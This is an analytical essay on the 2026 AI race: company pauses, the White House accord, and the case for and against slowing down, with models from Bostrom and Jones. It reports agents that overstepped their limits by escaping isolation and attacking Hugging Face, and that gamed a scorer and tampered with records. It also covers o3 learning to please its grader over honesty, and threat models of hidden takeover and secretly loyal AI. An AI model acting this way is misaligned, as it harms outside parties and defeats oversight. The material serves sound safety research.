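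In the week of September 21, OpenAI again stopped on its own, pausing training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without permission. On September 28 it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent but did not meet the company's standard.

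The next day, executives from six companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House: Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire independent auditors to test them, and set up board committees to review the results. These steps are voluntary, though the accord leaves open the possibility of making them law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

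The accord does not limit speed, so Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged. The same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up his terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Some companies were already doing part of what they signed. The accord could still help if auditors found dangers that made a company stop, as OpenAI had stopped twice. But each company would decide whether to act on the findings, and it alone would bear the losses from stopping.

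Anthropic's leader had called for the slowdown, but on November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the signatories object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause. By November 24, they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, from both safety researchers and accelerationists.

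The criticism of Anthropic's February decision is fair, but the decision does not make the company worse than its competitors. OpenAI's framework had a clause that allowed it to loosen its requirements, and Zuckerberg argued in August that delaying American models by even a month could endanger the country's lead. Anthropic had more commitments to withdraw because it had made more than most companies.

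### Whether anyone slowed down

On November 30, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January because of concerns about safety and security. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, so a delay there postpones everything that follows. The delays that companies disclosed in 2026 fall mainly on OpenAI and Anthropic:

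| When it began | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | About two months, until a similar model came out |
| July | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Release of Astra | No more than five weeks after the warning about its abilities |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | Until it was confident of further safeguards |
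| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A successor was public by November |
| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | Until January at the earliest |

OpenAI and Anthropic both paced themselves for a time, in the sense that they deliberately developed AI more slowly than they could have. OpenAI stopped some training in July although no rival had agreed to stop, and Anthropic delayed its next model although the accord did not require it. Their behavior counts against the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma.

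The industry as a whole did not slow down in a way users would have noticed. By November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model OpenAI had held back, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* Training could still have slowed, since skipping a training run in September would not affect releases until months later. Musk and Hassabis had also endorsed a slower pace, but the only training pauses reported in the news were at OpenAI and Anthropic.

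The pauses may also have been a smaller sacrifice than they appear. In September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan. A company in that position can move chips from training to serving paying customers. OpenAI did make one larger sacrifice by deciding not to sell shares to the public in 2026 while it worked on safety.

Most of these delays followed incidents or test results that could have brought the company lawsuits, resignations or embarrassment. They show that companies will slow down somewhat to avoid harm to themselves, much as participants in the race game acted somewhat more safely when the danger to their own winnings rose above 10 percent. The case against racing concerns a danger that would fall mostly on everyone else, and the year's evidence that companies will slow down to avoid that is thinner. Anthropic's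 delay may be the best test so far, because it comes before the next model exists, but nobody yet knows how long it will last or whether rivals will use the time to overtake.

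## Whether humans could lose control for good

The delays of 2026 matter for humanity's long-term future only if the AI that companies held back might have acted against people, and people could not have recovered. Since July, researchers have had much better evidence about how AI systems come to act against their developers' wishes. Whether a loss of control would be permanent is harder to study, because humanity has never lost control of its whole future.

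### Why many goals would favour gaining power

An AI system could seek power without valuing it for its own sake. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with most goals, and a switched-off system can't pursue any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different final goals would converge on the same means.

Suppose a system can reach four outcomes, one in which people switch it off and three that require it to keep running. If its training is equally likely to have left it with any ranking of the four, its top-ranked outcome requires it to keep running in 75 percent of cases. With 99 such outcomes instead of three, the figure is 99 percent. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, for ideal planners in simple mathematical environments, the best plan for most possible goals keeps many options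 open.

The assumption about rankings is the weak point, because developers don't draw goals at random. They reward systems for being useful, which includes stopping when told to, so training may rarely produce goals that favour resisting shutdown, even if such goals are common among all possible goals. Adam Bales's objections also apply here, since a system's goals may be too modest or too short-lived to require many resources, and acquiring resources is not the same as taking power over people.

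A system would also have to judge that a grab for power was worth the risk. Suppose it can get 60 percent of what it wants by cooperating, everything if it takes control, and nothing if it tries and fails. It should then try only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. A system with such goals would behave well until it became capable enough to exceed those odds. Good behaviour today is therefore only limited evidence that far more capable systems will behave well, even if their goals stay the same.

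Commercial competition may also make AI systems' goals less safe. A system that gives up easily is safer, but it sells less well because customers want agents that can work on a long task for days and find ways around obstacles.

### What happened at OpenAI in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well several models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents with weaker safeguards than it uses for public products, and it meant to keep most of them apart from each other and from the internet. Some agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

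OpenAI let three researchers investigate the agents' behaviour: two from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous abilities, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, many of them despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

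Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, although early accounts described a search for answer keys. OpenAI had never switched on a check on their methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

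OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a fairly clear case of an ordinary goal leading AI systems to gather power and undermine oversight. It reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might help the group. Others risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the rest. At least 20 percent of the agents whose records investigators studied showed an interest in tampering with those records, and about 7 percent succeeded in small tests.

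The agents were trying to fool a program, however, and Greenblatt (2026) writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. One reader of the investigators' findings suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description for systems that were trying very hard to finish a task. That may be right, but the argument about power never required malice. The agents' motive does affect the remedy. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Developers could remove much of the pressure by taking out impossible tasks and rewarding agents for giving up.

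Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Speaking for herself, she writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within six months, frontier agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The agents might recruit newer and stronger models and weaken the systems meant to detect the operation. As the company handed more work to AI, they could gain control of it, and later of governments and armies that depended on its models.

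Each stage of this path requires more than the July agents did. Cotra acknowledges that they were not trying hard to stay hidden or planning far ahead. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how their behaviour arose in training. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, depended on AI agents that were often unreliable to analyse the transcripts, and could not question the model that did most of the damage. Their findings make it hard to argue that misaligned AIs won't seek power or work together, but give little idea of how far either tendency would go.

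It is also uncertain whether haste was to blame. An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much this mattered. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing, whereas a company in less of a hurry might have investigated before resuming. But OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that helped produce the main model, and that training had reinforced it. A slower company using the same methods would have had the same problem, though it would have had more time to notice.

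### Models that learn to please their grader

The July agents spent days trying to work out what a scorer would reward. A model can score well in training because it does what its developers intend, or because it has learned to guess what the grader (the automated process that scores its work) will reward. As long as the grader rewards what developers intend, both kinds of model behave the same way, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

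Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took OpenAI's o3 at different stages of a reinforcement learning run with no safety training. They trained copies on thousands of invented memos, articles and similar documents. These taught one copy that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and taught another the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

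A copy from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a copy from earlier in training, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

The same pattern appeared with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader rather than users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. Its choices changed much less when two of these other authorities conflicted, which makes it less likely that training had simply made the model more responsive to anything it read.

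Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and companies normally give models safety training before releasing them. The effect may also depend on the developer's methods. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it.

There is a theoretical reason to expect more of this behaviour, though. *Physics of RL*, a post using a toy mathematical model, hypothesises that more varied training makes models more likely to reason about how to get reward. As a rough illustration, suppose training has 1,000 rounds. With 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced in about 100 rounds, and with 100 kinds, in about 10. Guessing what the grader will reward can be reinforced in all 1,000 rounds either way. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL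 Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and researchers can use it to test such arguments.

A model that pursues only high scores might be easy to control while people do the scoring. But if it became capable enough, taking over the grader would secure high scores more reliably than doing the work, and Højmark and colleagues warn of this as a possible extreme case. More time would not automatically help, since careful and careless developers see the same high scores. It would help developers who used it to run tests like these and look for training methods that produce a different result.

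### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. If AI does the work instead, that reason disappears, and people lose much of their power to demand better treatment.

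Wages have made up about 60 percent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. Companies therefore mostly employ people to make things that people want. As AI improves, competition pushes companies to give it first tasks and then decisions, because a company that has humans check everything is slower than one that doesn't. Workers and employers expect this and invest less in human skills, which makes replacing people even more attractive. As wages shrink relative to the economy, consumers have less influence over what companies produce.

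People could grow richer while their share of spending shrank. Suppose people direct 90 percent of spending today and AI systems direct 10 percent. If human spending grows by 3 percent a year and AI spending by 30 percent, people will spend 80 percent more after 20 years but direct only about 8 percent of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

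Competition for attention could change culture. If AI produces songs, news and companionship that hold people's interest at lower cost, publishers and platforms that insist on human work will lose their audience. Ideas would then spread because they suit the systems that produce and select them, whether or not they are good for people. Companies that profit from replacing workers could also use the money to make replacing them more acceptable.

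States need citizens to pay taxes, serve in armies and work in government offices. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think, and AI gives it new ways to influence them. Rivalry between states also puts pressure on governments to let AI make decisions, because officials who deliberate may react more slowly. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system as a step towards automatic nuclear retaliation, and that weaker states losing ground might now be tempted to automate such decisions.

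People might see all this happening and still fail to stop it. Voters could try to protect wages through the state, but companies that no longer needed workers would use their growing wealth to lobby the same state. The argument rests on incentives, however, and Kulveit and colleagues do not show how fast the process would go or when it would become irreversible. Companies also lose business when their AI makes bad decisions, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to favour human control. And a law can require every company to keep humans in charge, so that none is at a disadvantage for doing so, as long as voters still have enough power to get it passed and enforced.

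A pause by AI developers would not end this kind of competition, because the companies and governments that use AI are the ones competing. They could keep replacing people with the systems they already had. Legislatures would still have to act, though they would have more time to do so if stronger systems arrived more slowly.

### How a small group could entrench itself

A coup fails if enough soldiers and officials refuse to take part. Leopold Aschenbrenner fears that robot soldiers would remove this obstacle. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI might enable a coup in an established democracy as well as in a dictatorship.

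A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, could train systems to be secretly loyal to them and wait until the army and the civil service relied on those systems. If AI did the company's research, it could pass that loyalty on to each new generation of models. A group with sole access to the most capable AI could use it to plan a coup, hack its opponents and design weapons.

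If a group used AI systems to seize power, the same systems would help it stay in power. The group would not need the public's labour, so a general strike would achieve little. It could also control the loyalties of later AI systems, and so prevent a rival from seizing power the same way.

A race makes such a seizure of power easier if it produces one project that has a large lead and works in secret, and if it leaves little time for audits. A close race between several companies is less dangerous in this respect because the other companies' AI could help expose or resist a coup, which is Mark Zuckerberg's argument for competition.

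### What would make the loss permanent

Whether disempowerment is permanent depends on whether recovery keeps getting harder, because even a low yearly chance of recovery adds up if it stays constant. If people have a 2 percent chance of regaining control each year, they have about an 87 percent chance of regaining it within a century. But if the yearly chance starts at 10 percent and halves every year, the chance that they ever regain control is only about 19 percent.

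When people lost control of their governments in the past, the loss was usually not permanent. Dictators aged, their successors quarrelled, rival states intervened, and governments that failed to keep their people fed and loyal tended to collapse. Kulveit and colleagues note that even the worst regimes in history relied on human participation. This left people some influence and limited how badly a regime could fail them, but AI could remove that limit.

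AI could also remove the problem of succession. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could preserve a set of goals almost indefinitely. Unlike a human official, an AI system does not age, and its owners can keep exact copies of it in many places. If one copy began to drift from the original goals, the others could detect and correct it. The main threat to an institution run this way would be outside rivals, and a world government would have none.

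Dependence on AI would also make recovery harder, even if nobody intended it to. If AI ran power grids, hospitals and food supplies, and few people still knew how to run them without it, people might be unable to switch it off safely even if nothing prevented them from trying. Recovery would get harder each year as people with the old skills retired.

### Whether people would notice and recover

The July incident gives some support to the view that people would regain control. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and cut the agents off. OpenAI's monitoring later raised an alarm, and the company traced the activity to its agents within about a day. It then stopped the tests and locked away the main model. The agents also got in each other's way and sometimes ignored each other's requests to pause. People still owned the machines and could shut them down.

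But OpenAI was slow to recover, even though it builds such systems. The first message between agents dates from May 12, and the alarm came on July 19, nearly ten weeks later. By then, agents had gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Cotra fears that a later group, trying to hide from people and not just from a scorer, might not give such a clear warning.

The incident also weakens the hope that AI systems would keep each other in check. The internal model did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol joined in and accounted for about 5 percent of the activity, according to Greenblatt. Many agents readily helped their peers even when they gained nothing from it. However, all of them came from one company, and systems that competing developers trained for different purposes might be less likely to cooperate.

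People would probably have the best chance of keeping control early on, while AI still depended on them to build chips, maintain power stations and move goods. A misaligned system that needed human workers would have strong reason not to provoke them. It might therefore wait, so if AI seemed to serve people well during this period, that could mean either that it was safe or that it was waiting. With gradual disempowerment, the chance to act also comes early, while voters and workers still have influence. But the economy is growing then, and few of them see a reason to use that influence.

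### What experts estimate

The best-known surveys of experts predate the AI agents of 2026. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked different groups differently worded questions about the risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) debated the risks for months and gave their estimates.

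| Who answered | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Will AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Will humans' inability to control advanced AI cause such an outcome? | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 0.38% |

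Opinions varied widely around these medians. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave a chance of at least 10 percent. Their answers were also not very consistent. The group asked specifically about loss of control gave a higher median than the group asked about AI causing extinction or disempowerment in any way, although the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one.

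Neither survey asked how much a race would change the risk. Daniel Kokotajlo's rough estimates for a race and for Plan A imply that adopting the plan would remove most of the danger he sees. However, the two estimates measure slightly different things, and he helped write the plan.

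## What a slower pace would gain and cost

Slowing down AI development makes AI safer only if people use the extra time to learn how to make it safer. During a delay, people would also keep dying of diseases that advanced AI might cure. Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends on how quickly safety knowledge grows and on what people lose while they wait.

### When waiting lowers the risk

As in Gan's model, some of the danger from AI comes from living with it at its current level, and some from moving to stronger systems. Living with dangerous AI adds risk every year, for example because criminals get another year to attack power grids. Each move to a stronger system adds its risk only once, however long developers wait before making it.

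Suppose existing AI carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and the next step up carries a 20 percent chance if developers take it now. The table shows the total chance of catastrophe once they have taken the step.

| Years of waiting | Safety knowledge does not grow | The step's risk halves every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 24% | 14% |
| 10 | 28% | 14% |
| 20 | 35% | 19% |

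If nobody learns how to make the step safer, waiting only adds exposure. If the step's risk halves every five years, total risk is lowest after a wait of about eight years. At that point, another year of research cuts the step's risk by about one percentage point, and another year of exposure adds about as much. After 20 years, total risk is nearly back to where it started.

The example assumes that developers eventually take the step. MIRI would delay it until someone knew how to take it safely, and would accept the exposure in the meantime.

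### Whether safety research can run ahead

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) partly accepts the argument that safety researchers need advanced AI to study. He expects some progress before AGI exists, but much faster progress once researchers can test the finished system, with safeguards in place, before it is deployed. This faster pace would last until the easy discoveries ran out.

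In one of Bostrom's scenarios, research cuts the risk by 5 percent a year before AGI. Once AGI exists, the rate rises to 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months and 25 percent for the following year, then returns to 5 percent. At these rates, the first 1.3 years of work on the finished system cut the risk by 48 percent, about as much as almost 13 years of work before AGI. Bostrom assumes these rates rather than measuring them, and they are the main reason his model favours a pause late in development over one now.

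The evidence is mixed on how much researchers could learn from existing models during a slowdown. OpenAI's o3 was more than a year old when researchers found that it had learned to please its grader, so researchers can still learn from old models. But nobody could have observed hundreds of agents organising an attack on Hugging Face if the only models available had been too weak to do it.

Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he thinks a few months would not be enough to make superintelligence safe, even with help from expert AI. He said a misaligned system might hide its failures, and developers might have to stop several times along the way to repeat training runs with a different design. Safe development may therefore take some minimum amount of time.

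AI can already do some of this research. An August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. By contrast, the agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues failed at open-ended research, perhaps because, unlike the safety problem, it had no score to improve. Nobody has a reliable score for whether a far more capable system is aligned.

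The same AI also speeds up work on capabilities, so it helps safety catch up only if companies devote a larger share of it to safety. Under IFP's proposed definition of pacing, governments would identify the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks. Once a company crossed a threshold, governments would give it incentives to move chips and staff into safety, defences for society or services for customers. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster than it does today under such a policy.

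In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated how far effort and time together might reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He put the risk at about 45 percent in a world much like the present one, where perhaps ten people in each company are trying to put safety measures in place. With a strong international agreement, real enforcement and a slowdown, he put it at about 7 percent. The estimates are tentative, and the two worlds differ in political will as well as in time. Some of the 38-point difference would come from companies using safety measures they already know about, which they could adopt without delay.

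### Chips and algorithms that pile up during a pause

One objection to a pause is that it may only postpone progress, which would then come in a sudden jump when the pause ended. Suppose the world's compute doubles every year, and governments ban larger training runs for five years but let factories keep making chips. When the ban ends, developers have 32 times as much compute as they had at the start. If better algorithms also double the effective compute of each chip every year, the total increase is about 1,000-fold.

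After the pause, a developer could jump straight to a system that would otherwise have come after several smaller steps, so nobody would have had the chance to study the systems in between or get used to living with them. The pause would also have delayed superintelligence by much less than five years. Bostrom also describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware that no government can control.

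The objection is weak against short pauses. At the same rate of growth, the world's compute would increase by only 12 percent in two months. During a longer pause, governments could restrict chips as well as training, or follow Plan A and make new data centres easy to destroy. They could also end the pause gradually by limiting how much compute each new training run may use. Investors might buy fewer chips if nobody could use them to train larger models, although demand from customers would keep some factories running.

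None of these replies helps much if a pause collapses suddenly, because each side would then expect the other to use everything it had. IFP's version of pacing would keep AI's benefits flowing by moving chips to customer service, but companies could quickly move the same chips back to training. Even then, the resulting jump in AI capabilities would be worse than steady progress only if safety knowledge had not grown enough during the pause to compensate.

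### One year of deaths

Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day, which comes to about 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of the 8.3 billion people alive. If advanced AI could prevent all these deaths, delaying it by one year would save lives on average only if the delay lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

By this measure, a ten-year slowdown would mean losing about 7.5 points. Greenblatt's estimates differ by five times as much, but he was estimating the chance that misaligned AI takes over, which it might do without killing everyone.

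The 0.75 figure is close to an upper limit on the lives lost to delay, because no technology would stop every death at once. Bostrom himself expects clinical trials to slow the arrival of new treatments from systems just short of AGI. If AI would have saved only one in ten of the people who die during a year's delay, the threshold would fall to 0.075 points. Existing AI could also provide some of the benefits. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stopped improving today, it would change the world over the next 20 years as much as the internet did.

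Delay would also prolong poverty. If AI raised economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, a one-year delay would leave incomes about 7 percent lower for as long as the fast growth lasted. People in rich countries might hardly notice, but the loss could be serious for someone who cannot afford enough food or medicine.

Delay would also prolong humanity's exposure to other catastrophes, which worries Scott Alexander. The economist Growiec (2024), in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has about a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe this century, with roughly 10 percentage points of that coming from AI. That leaves about 7 points a century, or 0.07 a year, for everything else, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Even if aligned AI removed all these other dangers at once, a year's delay would cause only about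 a tenth as much expected loss through them as through ordinary deaths. Growiec opposes stopping all research on large AI models, but he wants governments to make safety research a high priority and consider slowing AI down.

### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. A better surgeon may become available, but the disease could kill the patient first.

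His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

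which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

Average life expectancy can be a poor guide, though. A technology that killed 90 percent of people and gave the rest 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 140. Some of Bostrom's later models reduce this problem by making extra years worth less to someone who already has many.

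Few people would choose between launching now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. Safety research cuts the risk at a steady rate *r*, starting from *p*. People die at a rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. Waiting is best until

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or not at all if this is negative. The table gives some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

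| Yearly fall in AI risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Fast research makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow research makes it pointless unless the initial risk is high.

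These results depend heavily on the death rate before the launch. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, so that people have 40 years left on average. But the real death rate is about 0.75 percent, because most people are young enough to have little chance of dying soon. His formula therefore counts more than three times as many deaths in the first year of a delay as would occur. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, a death rate of 0.75 percent lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because people alive now will die at a higher rate as they age. At 1 percent a year, the best wait is still almost nine years.

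The best delay also depends on how people value the future. If the initial risk is 50 percent and safety progress is 1 percent a year, discounting the future by 3 percent a year raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best delay returns to zero. Alignment pessimists' estimates fall in this part of the table or further towards its upper right, where Bostrom's general finding that delays should be modest is least reliable.

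When Bostrom assumes that safety progress speeds up once AGI exists, the best pause in his model usually lasts between a few months and a few years. In the scenario described earlier, with AGI five years away and an initial risk of 20 percent, it lasts about nine months. If people could also choose how fast to reach AGI, the best choice would be to reach it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

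A race makes the second half of that advice hard to follow. Like Aschenbrenner, Bostrom sees merit in using a lead to pause for safety work, partly because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But current leads are short, so someone who accepts his model has a reason to want a later pause agreed before anyone reaches AGI.

He also warns that a pause could do harm. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause later, when a pause would help more. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on weapons.

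In a 2026 response to the paper, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads it as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom has said that he would not endorse the paper's moral standpoint all things considered, because it counts only the interests of people now alive. Even those interests conflict, since a gravely ill person may have no hope of survival without an early launch, while a healthy child could wait decades for a safer one.

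### Jones on growth and survival

In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) starts from income rather than lifespan, asking how much existential risk people should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. When γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

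Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units of wellbeing. Without advanced AI, incomes eventually triple, and with it, they rise a hundredfold. Under log utility, a year of life is then worth 6 + ln 3 = 7.1 units without AI and 6 + ln 100 = 10.6 with it. People should take a chance *x* of extinction if

(1 − *x*) × 10.6 > 7.1,

so they should accept any risk up to 33 percent. If γ is 3, a year is worth 6.44 units without AI and 6.50 with it. There is almost nothing left to gain, and the highest acceptable risk is below 1 percent.

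Jones's own results follow the same pattern. Jones (2025) reports that people with log utility would accept a 33 percent risk, but that people with a γ of 2 or 3 would accept 2 percent or less. He explains that people who already live well need a fourth television less than they need more years to enjoy what they have.

This reasoning favours AI if AI can provide those years. If AI halved death rates, even people with a γ of 3 would accept a risk of about 25 percent, because they care about their total chance of dying, not whether cancer or AI causes it. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that longer life is the strongest reason to accept a large risk. Anyone who expects advanced AI to bring mainly wealth should be much more cautious.

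In Jones's basic model, people choose how far to use a dangerous technology, so the model doesn't address whether they should wait for a safer one. In a 2024 post, Houlden extended the model to include pauses. His code contained an error, and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases the original results had missed.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones estimates that avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the cases he considers, this justifies spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even without counting benefits to future generations.

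Delaying AI to make it safer would also mean giving up some economic growth. If a year's delay left incomes 7 percent lower, cutting the risk of death by one percentage point would be worth about as much as 14 years of that loss at today's incomes. This comparison leaves out AI's medical benefits, which matter more than growth in both Jones's and Bostrom's models.

### Counting people not yet born

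If future people count as much as those now alive, a year of worldwide deaths is equivalent to a much smaller risk of extinction. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that rate held for 1,000 years, extinction today would prevent some 130 billion births and end 8.3 billion present lives. A year of deaths would then match the expected loss of life from an extinction risk of about 0.045 percent, rather than 0.75 percent. If humanity lasted a million years, the figure would be about 0.00005 percent.

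This is why Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could be right if it made extinction less likely. But future people would also lose everything if another catastrophe struck during the delay, so the delay must reduce the risk from AI enough to offset that danger. If aligned AI would end all other existential risks, Ord's estimates imply that a year's delay must lower the risk from AI by about 0.07 percentage points to be worthwhile.

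People who care about future generations also have more reason to fear a pause that never ends. Suppose a pause has a 1 percent chance of becoming permanent, and that humanity would lose half the value of its future by giving up advanced AI forever. That risk alone is as bad as a 0.5 percent chance of extinction, or about seven years of exposure to the other catastrophes. For these people, whether a pause can end may matter more than whether it lasts two years or five.

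Some philosophers don't count possible people in this way, because they hold that nobody is worse off for never having been born. But permanent disempowerment might not prevent anyone from being born. It could leave billions of people in each generation alive but without a say in their future, and a comparison that counts only deaths would leave out that loss.

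## Whether China is racing and whether a slowdown could be enforced

Most benefits of slowing down depend on rivals slowing down too. Americans who oppose a slowdown often say that China would carry on regardless, so China's aims matter. Even if both governments wanted to slow down, each would need a way to check that the other was doing so.

### Where the story of the race came from

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, concludes in his chapter *The most dangerous fiction* (2026) that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

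*When the chips are down* (April 2026), which he wrote with three co-authors, traces how the story spread. One of them summarised the history in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American spy agencies of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. Opponents of a 2024 California bill to require safety tests said it would "let China take the lead on AI". The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had military contracts, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America had to win the "AI war".

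This history gives good reason to distrust some of the people who warn about China, but they could still be right, and not all of them stood to profit. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American concern in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI turned into concern about China in particular. Foundations and researchers worried about catastrophe helped shape American policy on this, including the foundation that is now Transformer's main funder.

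### What China's government says and pays for

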